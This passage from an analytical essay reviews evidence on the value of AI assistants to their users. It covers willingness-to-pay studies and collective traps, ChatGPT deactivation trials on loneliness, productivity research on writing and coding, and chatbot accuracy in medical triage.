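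Habit also makes it unclear how to estimate the payment people would want for a year without AI from the payment they would want for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the yearly amount might be more than twelve times the monthly one. If going without AI is hard mostly in the first few weeks, it would be less than twelve times.

### Products people keep because others use them

All the objections so far concern mistakes, by the respondents or in the sampling. A subtler objection is that even people who know exactly what a product is worth to them may demand a lot of money to give it up and still wish it had never existed.

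Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, showed this for social media. A student who leaves TikTok alone misses the jokes and the invitations while everyone else carries on. WTA counts the pain of being left out as part of the product's value, but nobody would feel that pain if TikTok didn't exist. For a free product, their argument comes down to one equation:

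$$\text{WTA when leaving alone} = \text{value of the product's existence} - u(0, X)$$

Here *u*(0, *X*) is how well off a non-user is when a share *X* of other people use the product, compared with a world where nobody does. If non-users lose out, *u*(0, *X*) is negative and WTA overstates the value the product adds. In a collective trap, a person's WTA is positive, but that person would be better off if the product didn't exist.

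To measure both sides, they ran an experiment with college students in the summer of 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first found how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then described a larger study in which all participating students would deactivate, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at that university. Some choices could count for real money. A computer drew the payment, and students could take part only if it was higher than the lowest amount they had accepted, so they gained nothing by exaggerating.

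| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave if the other participants are being paid to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of having all participants leave, including oneself | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Active users who would be better off without the platform | 60% | 46% |

On these averages, being the only one off TikTok costs a student $79 ($55 + $24). Under the ordinary WTA method, TikTok would have counted as a benefit of $55 per user.

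When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 272 users of map apps, the value of the apps' existence was large and positive. This suggests that the negative results for social media don't simply reflect students' dislike of technology companies or a set-up that pushes people towards negative answers. The bigger weakness is that many users declined to take part, partly because of privacy concerns. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join. Those who declined probably like the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who declined also said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

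AI assistants look more like maps than like TikTok in one respect, since a person who stops using Claude isn't left out socially. In schoolwork and job applications, however, success often depends on doing better than others, so a student without an assistant may fall behind only because classmates have one.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, come closest to testing this. They measured how much roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain would pay for a teenager's three-month premium AI subscription if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in the area used AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, the amount rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, and was over 60 percent higher at 80 percent than at 20.

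In follow-up experiments, learning about other people's use of AI barely changed parents' beliefs about its quality. This points to social pressure, rather than parents taking others' use as a sign that AI works well. Some parents also read that students with access to GPT had done nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. These parents became more likely to support banning AI in schools, but were willing to pay just as much for the subscription.

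Parents who want a ban but still pay are behaving as people in a trap would. But the experiment didn't measure what parents would pay for every teenager to lose access, so it can't show how many parents would be better off if that happened. It also concerned premium subscriptions for children, whereas most adult use of assistants, such as asking about a rash or a recipe, involves no competition. No published study appears to have offered assistant users a joint deactivation like the one for TikTok.

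A trap could arise without any social pressure. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a mathematical model in which an assistant draws people away from sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and those sites become less useful as people leave. In some cases, all users end up worse off than if the assistant had never existed. Similarly, in the village whose tomato expert moved away, a WTA survey would count the gardeners' new dependence on the assistant as a benefit.

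## What happens to users' wellbeing when they stop

Willingness to accept (WTA) reflects people's choices, which depend on how they expect life to be without the assistant, and they may be wrong. They may also choose based on goals other than happiness, such as getting their accounts done on time. The direct way to learn whether they would feel better or worse without the assistant is to have some of them stop using it, then ask how they are doing.

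Deactivation experiments randomly assign some users to stop using their assistant and others to continue. The two groups should be alike at the start, so a later difference in loneliness, for example, probably comes from stopping. People who stop also turn to whatever they would really use instead, so researchers don't have to guess what would replace the assistant.

Economists had already used this design on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported higher wellbeing. Afterward they used Facebook less and valued it less, which suggests the usual measures overstate consumer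 surplus.

The effects on mood can be small. Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran two bigger experiments before the 2020 election. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) The comparison groups also deactivated their accounts, but only for the first week.

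### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment from May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 people to two weeks without any AI assistant and 319 to a single day without one. People on the long break earned an $80 bonus if they kept to it, and the others earned $5.71. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, such as Gemini, so the researchers had to rely on participants to report that.

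Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of participants. About a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past chats. The trial is therefore more relevant to ordinary assistants than to companions. Many earlier experiments had introduced people to AI. Dora Zhao, the trial's lead author, says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that her team instead had people stop because assistants had become common and she wanted to know about sustained use.

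The table shows how the long-break group differed from the one-day group, after allowing for where each started.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
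| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Emotional state, two weeks after the break | +0.08 | No |
| Broader psychological wellbeing, two weeks after the break | +0.07 | No |

Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly during the break either. The average difference in time spent socialising over the fortnight was not significant (p = 0.077), although the abstract reports a significant increase. The difference did grow significantly as the days went by.

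A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one on the long break would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Zhao and colleagues think that assistants displace small exchanges with other people, so someone who can't use ChatGPT will ask a relative for a recipe or brainstorm with a colleague instead. When asked how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of participants on the long break mentioned going to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, and 18.8% described seeking out more interaction in general. Another 42.3% reported little or no change.

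Stopping had about the same effect on loneliness however much time people said they spent with AI each day, whereas you would expect the heaviest users to gain most if assistants crowd out other people. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because they had come to use the assistant in more of their routines. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, so people who signed up early may differ from latecomers in other ways.

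### How far to trust the result

Many participants dropped out, especially from the one-day control group. In the long-break group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the controls, probably because the long-break group had $80 at stake. If the controls who left were doing better than those who stayed, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the full group, making the break look more helpful than it was. By a rough calculation, the extra dropouts would need to have ended up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who stayed to produce the whole gap of 0.10. That is a large difference, but a smaller one could still account for part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the dropouts and got estimates of similar size and direction. This check used the simpler before-and-after comparison they had originally planned, so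 it also gives some reassurance about their switch to a different statistical model.

All the outcomes are self-reported, and participants who went two weeks without AI may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. The one-day break for the controls should make the purpose of the study harder to guess, but participants still knew whether they had stopped for one day or fourteen. However, the two-week group didn't report better moods, which they probably would have done if they simply wanted to report good news.

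The imprecision of the estimates is a bigger concern. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. The 95% interval for the main loneliness effect, calculated from their p-value, is roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost nothing. Estimates that only just reach significance also tend to be too large. The interval at follow-up is about −0.30 to −0.03. It overlaps so much with the first that the effect's apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 may well be noise.

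It is a little odd that the drop in loneliness lasted. By the follow-up, participants were free to use AI again, and the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear reduction in use compared with the controls. If everyday use takes the place of time with other people, some of the loneliness should have started to return. Perhaps the break revived habits that continued afterward, such as eating lunch with colleagues. Or perhaps people were proud of having completed the break. Those on the long break did report feeling more competent and more in control of their lives at follow-up, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

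The trial also leaves out the people who value assistants most, since only those willing to stop for $40 a week could enrol. A dyslexic office worker who relies on ChatGPT for every email would probably have refused, and might have been miserable during the fortnight without it. The same restriction weakens the finding that working time didn't change significantly, since it covers only people who were willing to stop. The trial also measured hours worked, not how much people got done.

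Stopping probably made these users slightly less lonely for a few weeks, without making them noticeably happier. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result doesn't favor its product.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Other researchers have tested the effects of using an assistant rather than stopping. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

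During Fang and colleagues' month-long trial, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with real people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

Their best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on it. These differences were small, and participants chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may well chat more and also finish the month lonelier. Use was also modest, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

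Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot, and those who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, for the same amount of daily use. This result doesn't show how either group would compare with people who had no chatbot.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial by researchers mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. For advice that a grading model rated as high-stakes, the figure was still over 60%.

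Discussing a problem didn't seem to do people much good. Right after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had talked about hobbies, which isn't surprising after 20 minutes on a subject like a bad marriage. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and both groups were roughly back where they had started.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. The likelier explanation is that people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better. Advice based on the user's personal details led to slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than generic advice, but no higher than chatting about hobbies.

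The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which goes a bit far. Since the control group talked to GPT-4o as well, the trial can't rule out a benefit that both kinds of conversation share. One chat is also a small dose, and three weeks is a short time for a career change to pay off. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so their trial is a poor guide to rare disasters. (The filter had little to do: after a manual review, they judged that 0.09% of replies might have contained harmful advice.)

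Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested much greater exposure to AI. They adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

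These trials conflict less with Zhao and colleagues' findings than they might seem to. A few assigned minutes of use a day probably replace very little, while an assistant that someone has used for years may have replaced hundreds of small questions they would have asked other people. Neither kind of trial found that having a chatbot made people feel lastingly better.

### Why surveys of heavy users can't settle it

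Surveys sometimes find that people who use chatbots heavily are more depressed or lonelier than others, but this link can appear even when the chatbot does no harm. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are depressed, and 30% of them use an assistant heavily because they are awake at night and don't feel like calling anyone. Only 10% of the other 800 are heavy users.

The town then has 140 heavy users, of whom 60 (43%) are depressed, compared with 140 of the other 860 residents (16%). A survey would show depression to be more than twice as common among heavy users, although the assistant had no effect on anybody. Now suppose the assistant cures 10 of the 60. The rate among heavy users drops to 36%, which is still more than twice the rate among everyone else, so the assistant would look harmful even though it helped.

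Following the same people over time only partly establishes whether AI use came before a change in wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The link may be causal, but losing a job or a partner during that year could also lead someone to a chatbot and make them unhappy. Only 37.1% answered the second survey, and the standard statistical correction used for this depends on assumptions about why the others dropped out. The result also may not apply to people who use ChatGPT for tasks such as spreadsheets, most of whom aren't looking for company as Character.AI users are.

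Public opinion is an even weaker guide. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. In the survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% weren't sure. Opinion was similar on depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and closer on stress (29% hurt, 22% help). Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, but they were also the most likely to say chatbots do more to hurt lonely people (49%).

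This survey measures Americans' beliefs about chatbots rather than chatbots' actual effects. Most respondents were presumably judging other people's use, and news coverage of a few terrible cases may have shaped their answers. The question was also about people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, so the answers can't be checked against a trial of people who mostly wanted help with work.

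### Valuing a product without being happier for it

People can want an assistant for good reasons that have little to do with how they feel. A shopkeeper who writes to suppliers in her third language may value ChatGPT highly because it helps her write the letters correctly. Her answers on a loneliness scale wouldn't change if she stopped using it, but that wouldn't mean the letters were worthless to her.

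People can also keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of this in their month-long trial. On a 100-point scale, participants found the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, though most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. A survey in the fourth week asking how much they would need to be paid to give up the chatbot would have measured their reluctance to lose it, but not the decline in their enjoyment.

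The steered model wasn't a consumer product, but ordinary assistants share some of its warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from neutral to their warmest version.

A break from an assistant might change what people think it is worth, as a break from Facebook did. Zhao and colleagues made their $40 offer only before the break, so their trial can't show whether participants would have asked for less after it.

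A person can also end up lonelier without ever making a bad choice. Someone cooking dinner who wants to know whether yoghurt can replace cream will get a faster and probably better answer from Claude than from their sister, and might well pay to keep using Claude. Calling their sister would have been worth something too, but they weren't considering that when they asked Claude, and they probably won't consider it when an economist asks what the assistant is worth to them.

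## Time saved at work and at home

The cook who asks Claude about yoghurt instead of calling their sister gets dinner on the table a few minutes sooner. Time savings like this are much of what people mean when they say AI makes them productive, but the word can also mean that the result is better, that more gets produced overall, or that somebody ends up with more free time. One of these can happen without the others. Someone who can write a letter in half the time may write twice as many letters, or write the same number and either go home early or wait just as long for the replies.

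### Faster and better on a single task

The best-known early evidence comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Noy and Zhang. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, rewarded good work, and randomly gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their writing was 18% higher. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the others to say they used ChatGPT in their real jobs, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

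Someone who takes 40% less time per letter could write 67% more letters in an hour (1 ÷ 0.6), but only if they had more letters to write. The tasks were also easier to hand over to ChatGPT than many real ones. According to MIT News' *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks*, they didn't require precise factual accuracy or knowledge of a company's goals, so the writers could skip much of the checking that a real letter needs.

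An assistant can improve people's work a lot while saving them little time, so measuring only time can make it seem to have little benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to read a short report, work out what was going wrong in a business, and explain it in a reply to an imaginary boss's email. About half of them had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Without it, people took between 10 and 11 minutes. The assistant saved people with less education about 1 minute and those with more education about 1.5 minutes, but it raised their scores by 1.24 and 0.83 standard deviations respectively, which are very large effects. The gap in scores between the two groups shrank from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations.

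The true effect may be slightly larger, since an estimated 13% of the people without the assistant used AI against the rules. But the benefit may be smaller at home, where people have to supply the background themselves, because the researchers had loaded the boss's report into the assistant in advance. Among participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its whole text into their answer. The answers were better, but that doesn't mean the participants became better at writing them, and some people may even lose skill this way.

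### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is the clearest example of how a gain on one task can shrink before it reaches anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

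| Stage of the work | Level after adopting the AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers who adopted the tools made 140% more commits but only 30% more releases, excluding agents that work alone. The usual summary slightly overstates the drop because it compares the 30% with a 180% rise in commits that includes those agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software by design, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, although adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends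 beforehand.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains fade because people still have to review, test and launch what the tools write. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left ones are useless. The researchers' estimate for AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is close to that. In a simplified version with equal weights, finished output *Y* depends on code *C* and human effort *H* like this:

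$$Y = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2} H^{-3} \right)^{-1/3}$$

If both start at 1 and *H* stays there, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Software benefits people only if someone uses it. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces that the researchers examined, but people's total use of apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Using a different method, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output of shared code by only 3.6%.

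### Where the time goes at work

Time savings across a whole job are much smaller than those on a well-chosen task. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the past week said it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost no time. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. Fisher (2025) reports a saving of 2.8% from another survey, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day.

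Suh and Oh also asked workers how much they now produced if their output before AI was 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, almost zero, and 36% of users said they produced less than before. The correlation doesn't rule out that AI raises output, since it would also be zero if workers produced 10% more on average regardless of how much time they saved. A worker who uses AI to finish three reports instead of two in the same hours benefits without saving any time, and so does one who finishes the same two reports sooner, without producing more. The survey mainly shows that time saved is a poor guide to output, though some of the mismatch is probably noise because workers had to estimate both numbers themselves.

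Suh and Oh think most of the benefit goes to workers as leisure on the job. Users reported that the share of their work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If they stayed at work as long as before, that would account for less than half of the time they saved. People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in output.

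Workers don't always get to keep the time AI saves them. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees, where AI made people more productive without reducing their workload. The researchers warned that employers might come to expect the faster pace all the time.

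### Browsing at home

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied how people spend their own time online. They used browsing records from American home computers from 2021 to 2024, and had a language model sort 160,000 websites into productive sites (such as search, shopping and coursework), leisure sites (such as Facebook and Twitch) and mixed sites (such as YouTube). They conclude that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased households' leisure browsing and left their time on productive sites unchanged.

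An event such as losing a job could change both a household's browsing and its use of ChatGPT, so comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but doesn't otherwise affect how their browsing changes. They chose households' browsing habits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A household that spent a lot of time on Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet had more use for a chatbot than one that mostly watched Netflix.

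Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 households have similar incomes, ages and locations, but one group's 2021 habits overlapped one standard deviation more with what ChatGPT can do. By the end of 2024, about 25 more households in that group had tried ChatGPT, and the group's leisure browsing had grown by about 4% more. The method attributes all of the extra growth to those 25 households. On the study's logarithmic scale, that works out to 4.5 times as much leisure browsing for each of them.

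An estimate like this is fragile because the method also magnifies errors. Suppose the first group's leisure browsing would have grown by 1% more anyway, perhaps because students who needed Quizlet in 2021 had since left school. The method would then wrongly attribute to ChatGPT an increase in leisure browsing of about 50% for each adopting household. Blank and colleagues found no such difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT came out, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a later difference.

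The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% interval for leisure browsing, calculated from the published results, runs from 1.1 to about 18 times the earlier level. For productive browsing, it runs from about a third of the earlier level to nearly three times that level, so "unchanged" means that the researchers couldn't detect a change. The increase in leisure's share of browsing, about 31 percentage points, is better established.

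Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT freed up the time for this extra leisure, and they show that people mostly use it alongside chores. In the half-hours when households visited ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, compared with about 55% for similar households that never used it. But if the extra leisure had come from time saved on online chores, productive browsing should have fallen and total browsing should have stayed about the same. In their estimates, total browsing more than tripled and productive browsing didn't fall. The extra hours would then have come from something the records don't cover, such as phones, television or sleep.

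The paper also claims that ChatGPT makes productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, but this is inferred from a model, not measured. People who browse more usually spend more time on productive sites too. These households didn't, and the model attributes the difference to efficiency. Other assumptions in the same table give gains as low as 1%. The percentages are also "scaled": the model shrinks them according to how quickly extra productive time loses its value to people. If the scaling is undone using the paper's preferred assumptions, even the 76% would mean doing online chores about 32 times as fast. That isn't believable as an average or comparable with the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment. I trust the paper's finding of a shift towards leisure much more than its efficiency figure.

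More time for leisure browsing may not be worth much either. People who stopped using Facebook for a few weeks became slightly happier, so an extra hour on it is not clearly a benefit.

### What offices can show about kitchens

Of these studies, only Blank and colleagues' is about consumers using an assistant in their own time. Suh and Oh's survey and Demirer and colleagues' data concern workplaces. Noy and Zhang's experiment and the Argentine experiment used work tasks, although the Argentine participants weren't recruited through employers. Work use and consumer use overlap, since roughly three in ten consumer ChatGPT messages are about work.

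The effects on single tasks probably carry over best from work to home. Writing a cover letter, for example, is much the same task in either place. The Argentine results suggest that people with less training may gain the most in quality. Time savings should be smaller when the alternative is already quick. In the British trial on political knowledge, chatbot users finished only about two minutes sooner than people who used a search engine.

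The workplace findings on output and free time are a poorer guide to home use, because they depend on employers. A salaried worker who finishes early may have to stay at their desk, while someone who finishes their tax return early can spend the extra time as they like. Tasks at home can still be held up by other people, though. An assistant can help someone fill in a visa application in ten minutes, but the consulate won't process it any faster. Companies also often have someone who reviews the work, while at home the user has to catch the mistakes.

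### What an hour saved is worth

To weigh saved time against harm, you need a price for it. A simple formula is

$$\text{value} = v \times (S - C)$$

where *S* is the number of hours saved before any checking, *C* is the time spent checking and correcting what the assistant wrote, and *v* is the value of an hour.

Suppose someone who earns $30 an hour after tax saves three hours a month on letters, forms and travel plans. A freelancer with clients waiting can sell the extra hours, so *v* is $30. Most people on a salary can't, so for them *v* is what they would pay for an extra hour of free time, say $15. Hardman claims in *The Illusion AI Productivity Gains* that more than two of every six hours saved at work go on corrections and rewrites. This is a second-hand figure from a newsletter, so the one-third for checking in the table is only an illustration.

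| Time saved in a month | Valued at the wage ($30) | Valued as leisure ($15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, no checking | $90 | $45 |
| 3 hours, minus 1 hour of checking | $60 | $30 |
| 3 hours, minus 4 hours of checking | −$30 | −$15 |

The same three hours are worth $90 or $30 depending on two choices that a headline about time saved rarely mentions. Skipping the checks seems to recover the lost money, but it leaves the errors in, and those have costs of their own. (Subtracting the checking would be a mistake if people had already allowed for it when they reported how much time they saved.)

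Analysts can also easily count the same hour twice. If a Korean office worker spends a saved hour chatting by the coffee machine, it is worth something to her as leisure, but her employer gets no extra output from it. Willingness to accept (WTA) presumably already includes the value of the time AI saves people, so adding that value separately would count it again. The median user's WTA of $11.48 a month equals about 46 minutes of free time at $15 an hour, so even a modest time saving could account for the whole amount.

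## Health information

The value of a health answer is harder to estimate than that of saved time, because it can range from nothing to a life saved. Daily Briefing's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures that one in four ChatGPT users sends a health-related prompt each week and that more than 40 million people ask about health each day. With some 900 million weekly users, a quarter would be well over 200 million people.

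*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that close to 20% of health-related AI chats involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition, so most are probably about other things. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists low-stakes uses where chatbots can help, such as translating jargon or summarising test results. Researchers have mostly tested symptom questions, where doctors can agree on a right answer and a wrong answer can be fatal.

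### What a medical exam score leaves out

Language models now do very well on medical licensing exams. But an exam question includes all the relevant facts, and only the model's answer counts. A patient has to describe the problem without knowing which details are important, understand the reply, and then act on it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of the models' medical knowledge is lost when the public uses them. In autumn 2024, they asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others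 had listed the conditions that fitted.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew, so the study roughly compared the models with a search engine, not a doctor.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
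| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. On the more important choice of what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

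Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in almost the same words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

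One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor reason because chatbots can also be confident when they are wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

Tests without real users would have missed most of this. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% in scenarios where fewer than 20% of their users got the answer right. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

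Nobody in the trial was ill, and people might try harder when the symptoms are their own. But that applies to both groups, so it doesn't obviously favour either. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because newer ones may well choose the right course of action more often. However, all three models could already identify the conditions in 2024, so a newer model can only help users with that task by getting more information from them or explaining its answers better.

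No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with the models people use now. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered a much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared an AI chatbot with a search engine among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Its results don't seem to be public yet.

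### Assistants that interview the patient

Breda and colleagues at Google tested whether an assistant should ask users about their symptoms, as doctors do, instead of waiting for them to mention the right one. The study included 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer assistants do, while the other four interviewed the user before offering a list of possible diagnoses.

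The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Those that followed the questions medical schools teach (77.5% accurate) were not clearly better than those that made up their own (72.1%). The gain from interviewing fits the Oxford transcripts, where many people left something out.

The paper also reports that the chatbot did better than doctors at diagnosis. A panel of clinicians read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know which list was whose, judged the chatbot's more accurate. But the panel could only read a transcript of somebody else's interview, while a doctor in a clinic can ask a follow-up question or press on the patient's stomach. The chatbot's advantage was largest where the panel weren't confident in their own diagnosis, which is when they would most want to question or examine the patient.

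This study counted a list of five diagnoses as accurate if it included the one the person later reported getting from a health professional. Participants in the Oxford study struggled to choose between two suggestions, so a list of five that includes the right one may not help people much. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had a diagnosis to report, about 9% of the total, so we can't tell from them whether the chatbot led anyone to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have.

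### Sending the sick home and the well to hospital

Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Under-triage means sending a sick person home or telling them to wait when they shouldn't. Over-triage means sending a well person to hospital, which takes up their day, may leave them with a large bill, and lengthens the queue for everyone else. An assistant could avoid under-triage entirely by telling every user to go to the emergency department, so neither error rate means much without the other.

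OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues carried out within days of the launch. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and gender to make 960 prompts. Three doctors set the correct answers using clinical guidelines, so the test compared ChatGPT Health with doctors' judgment of written cases and involved no patients.

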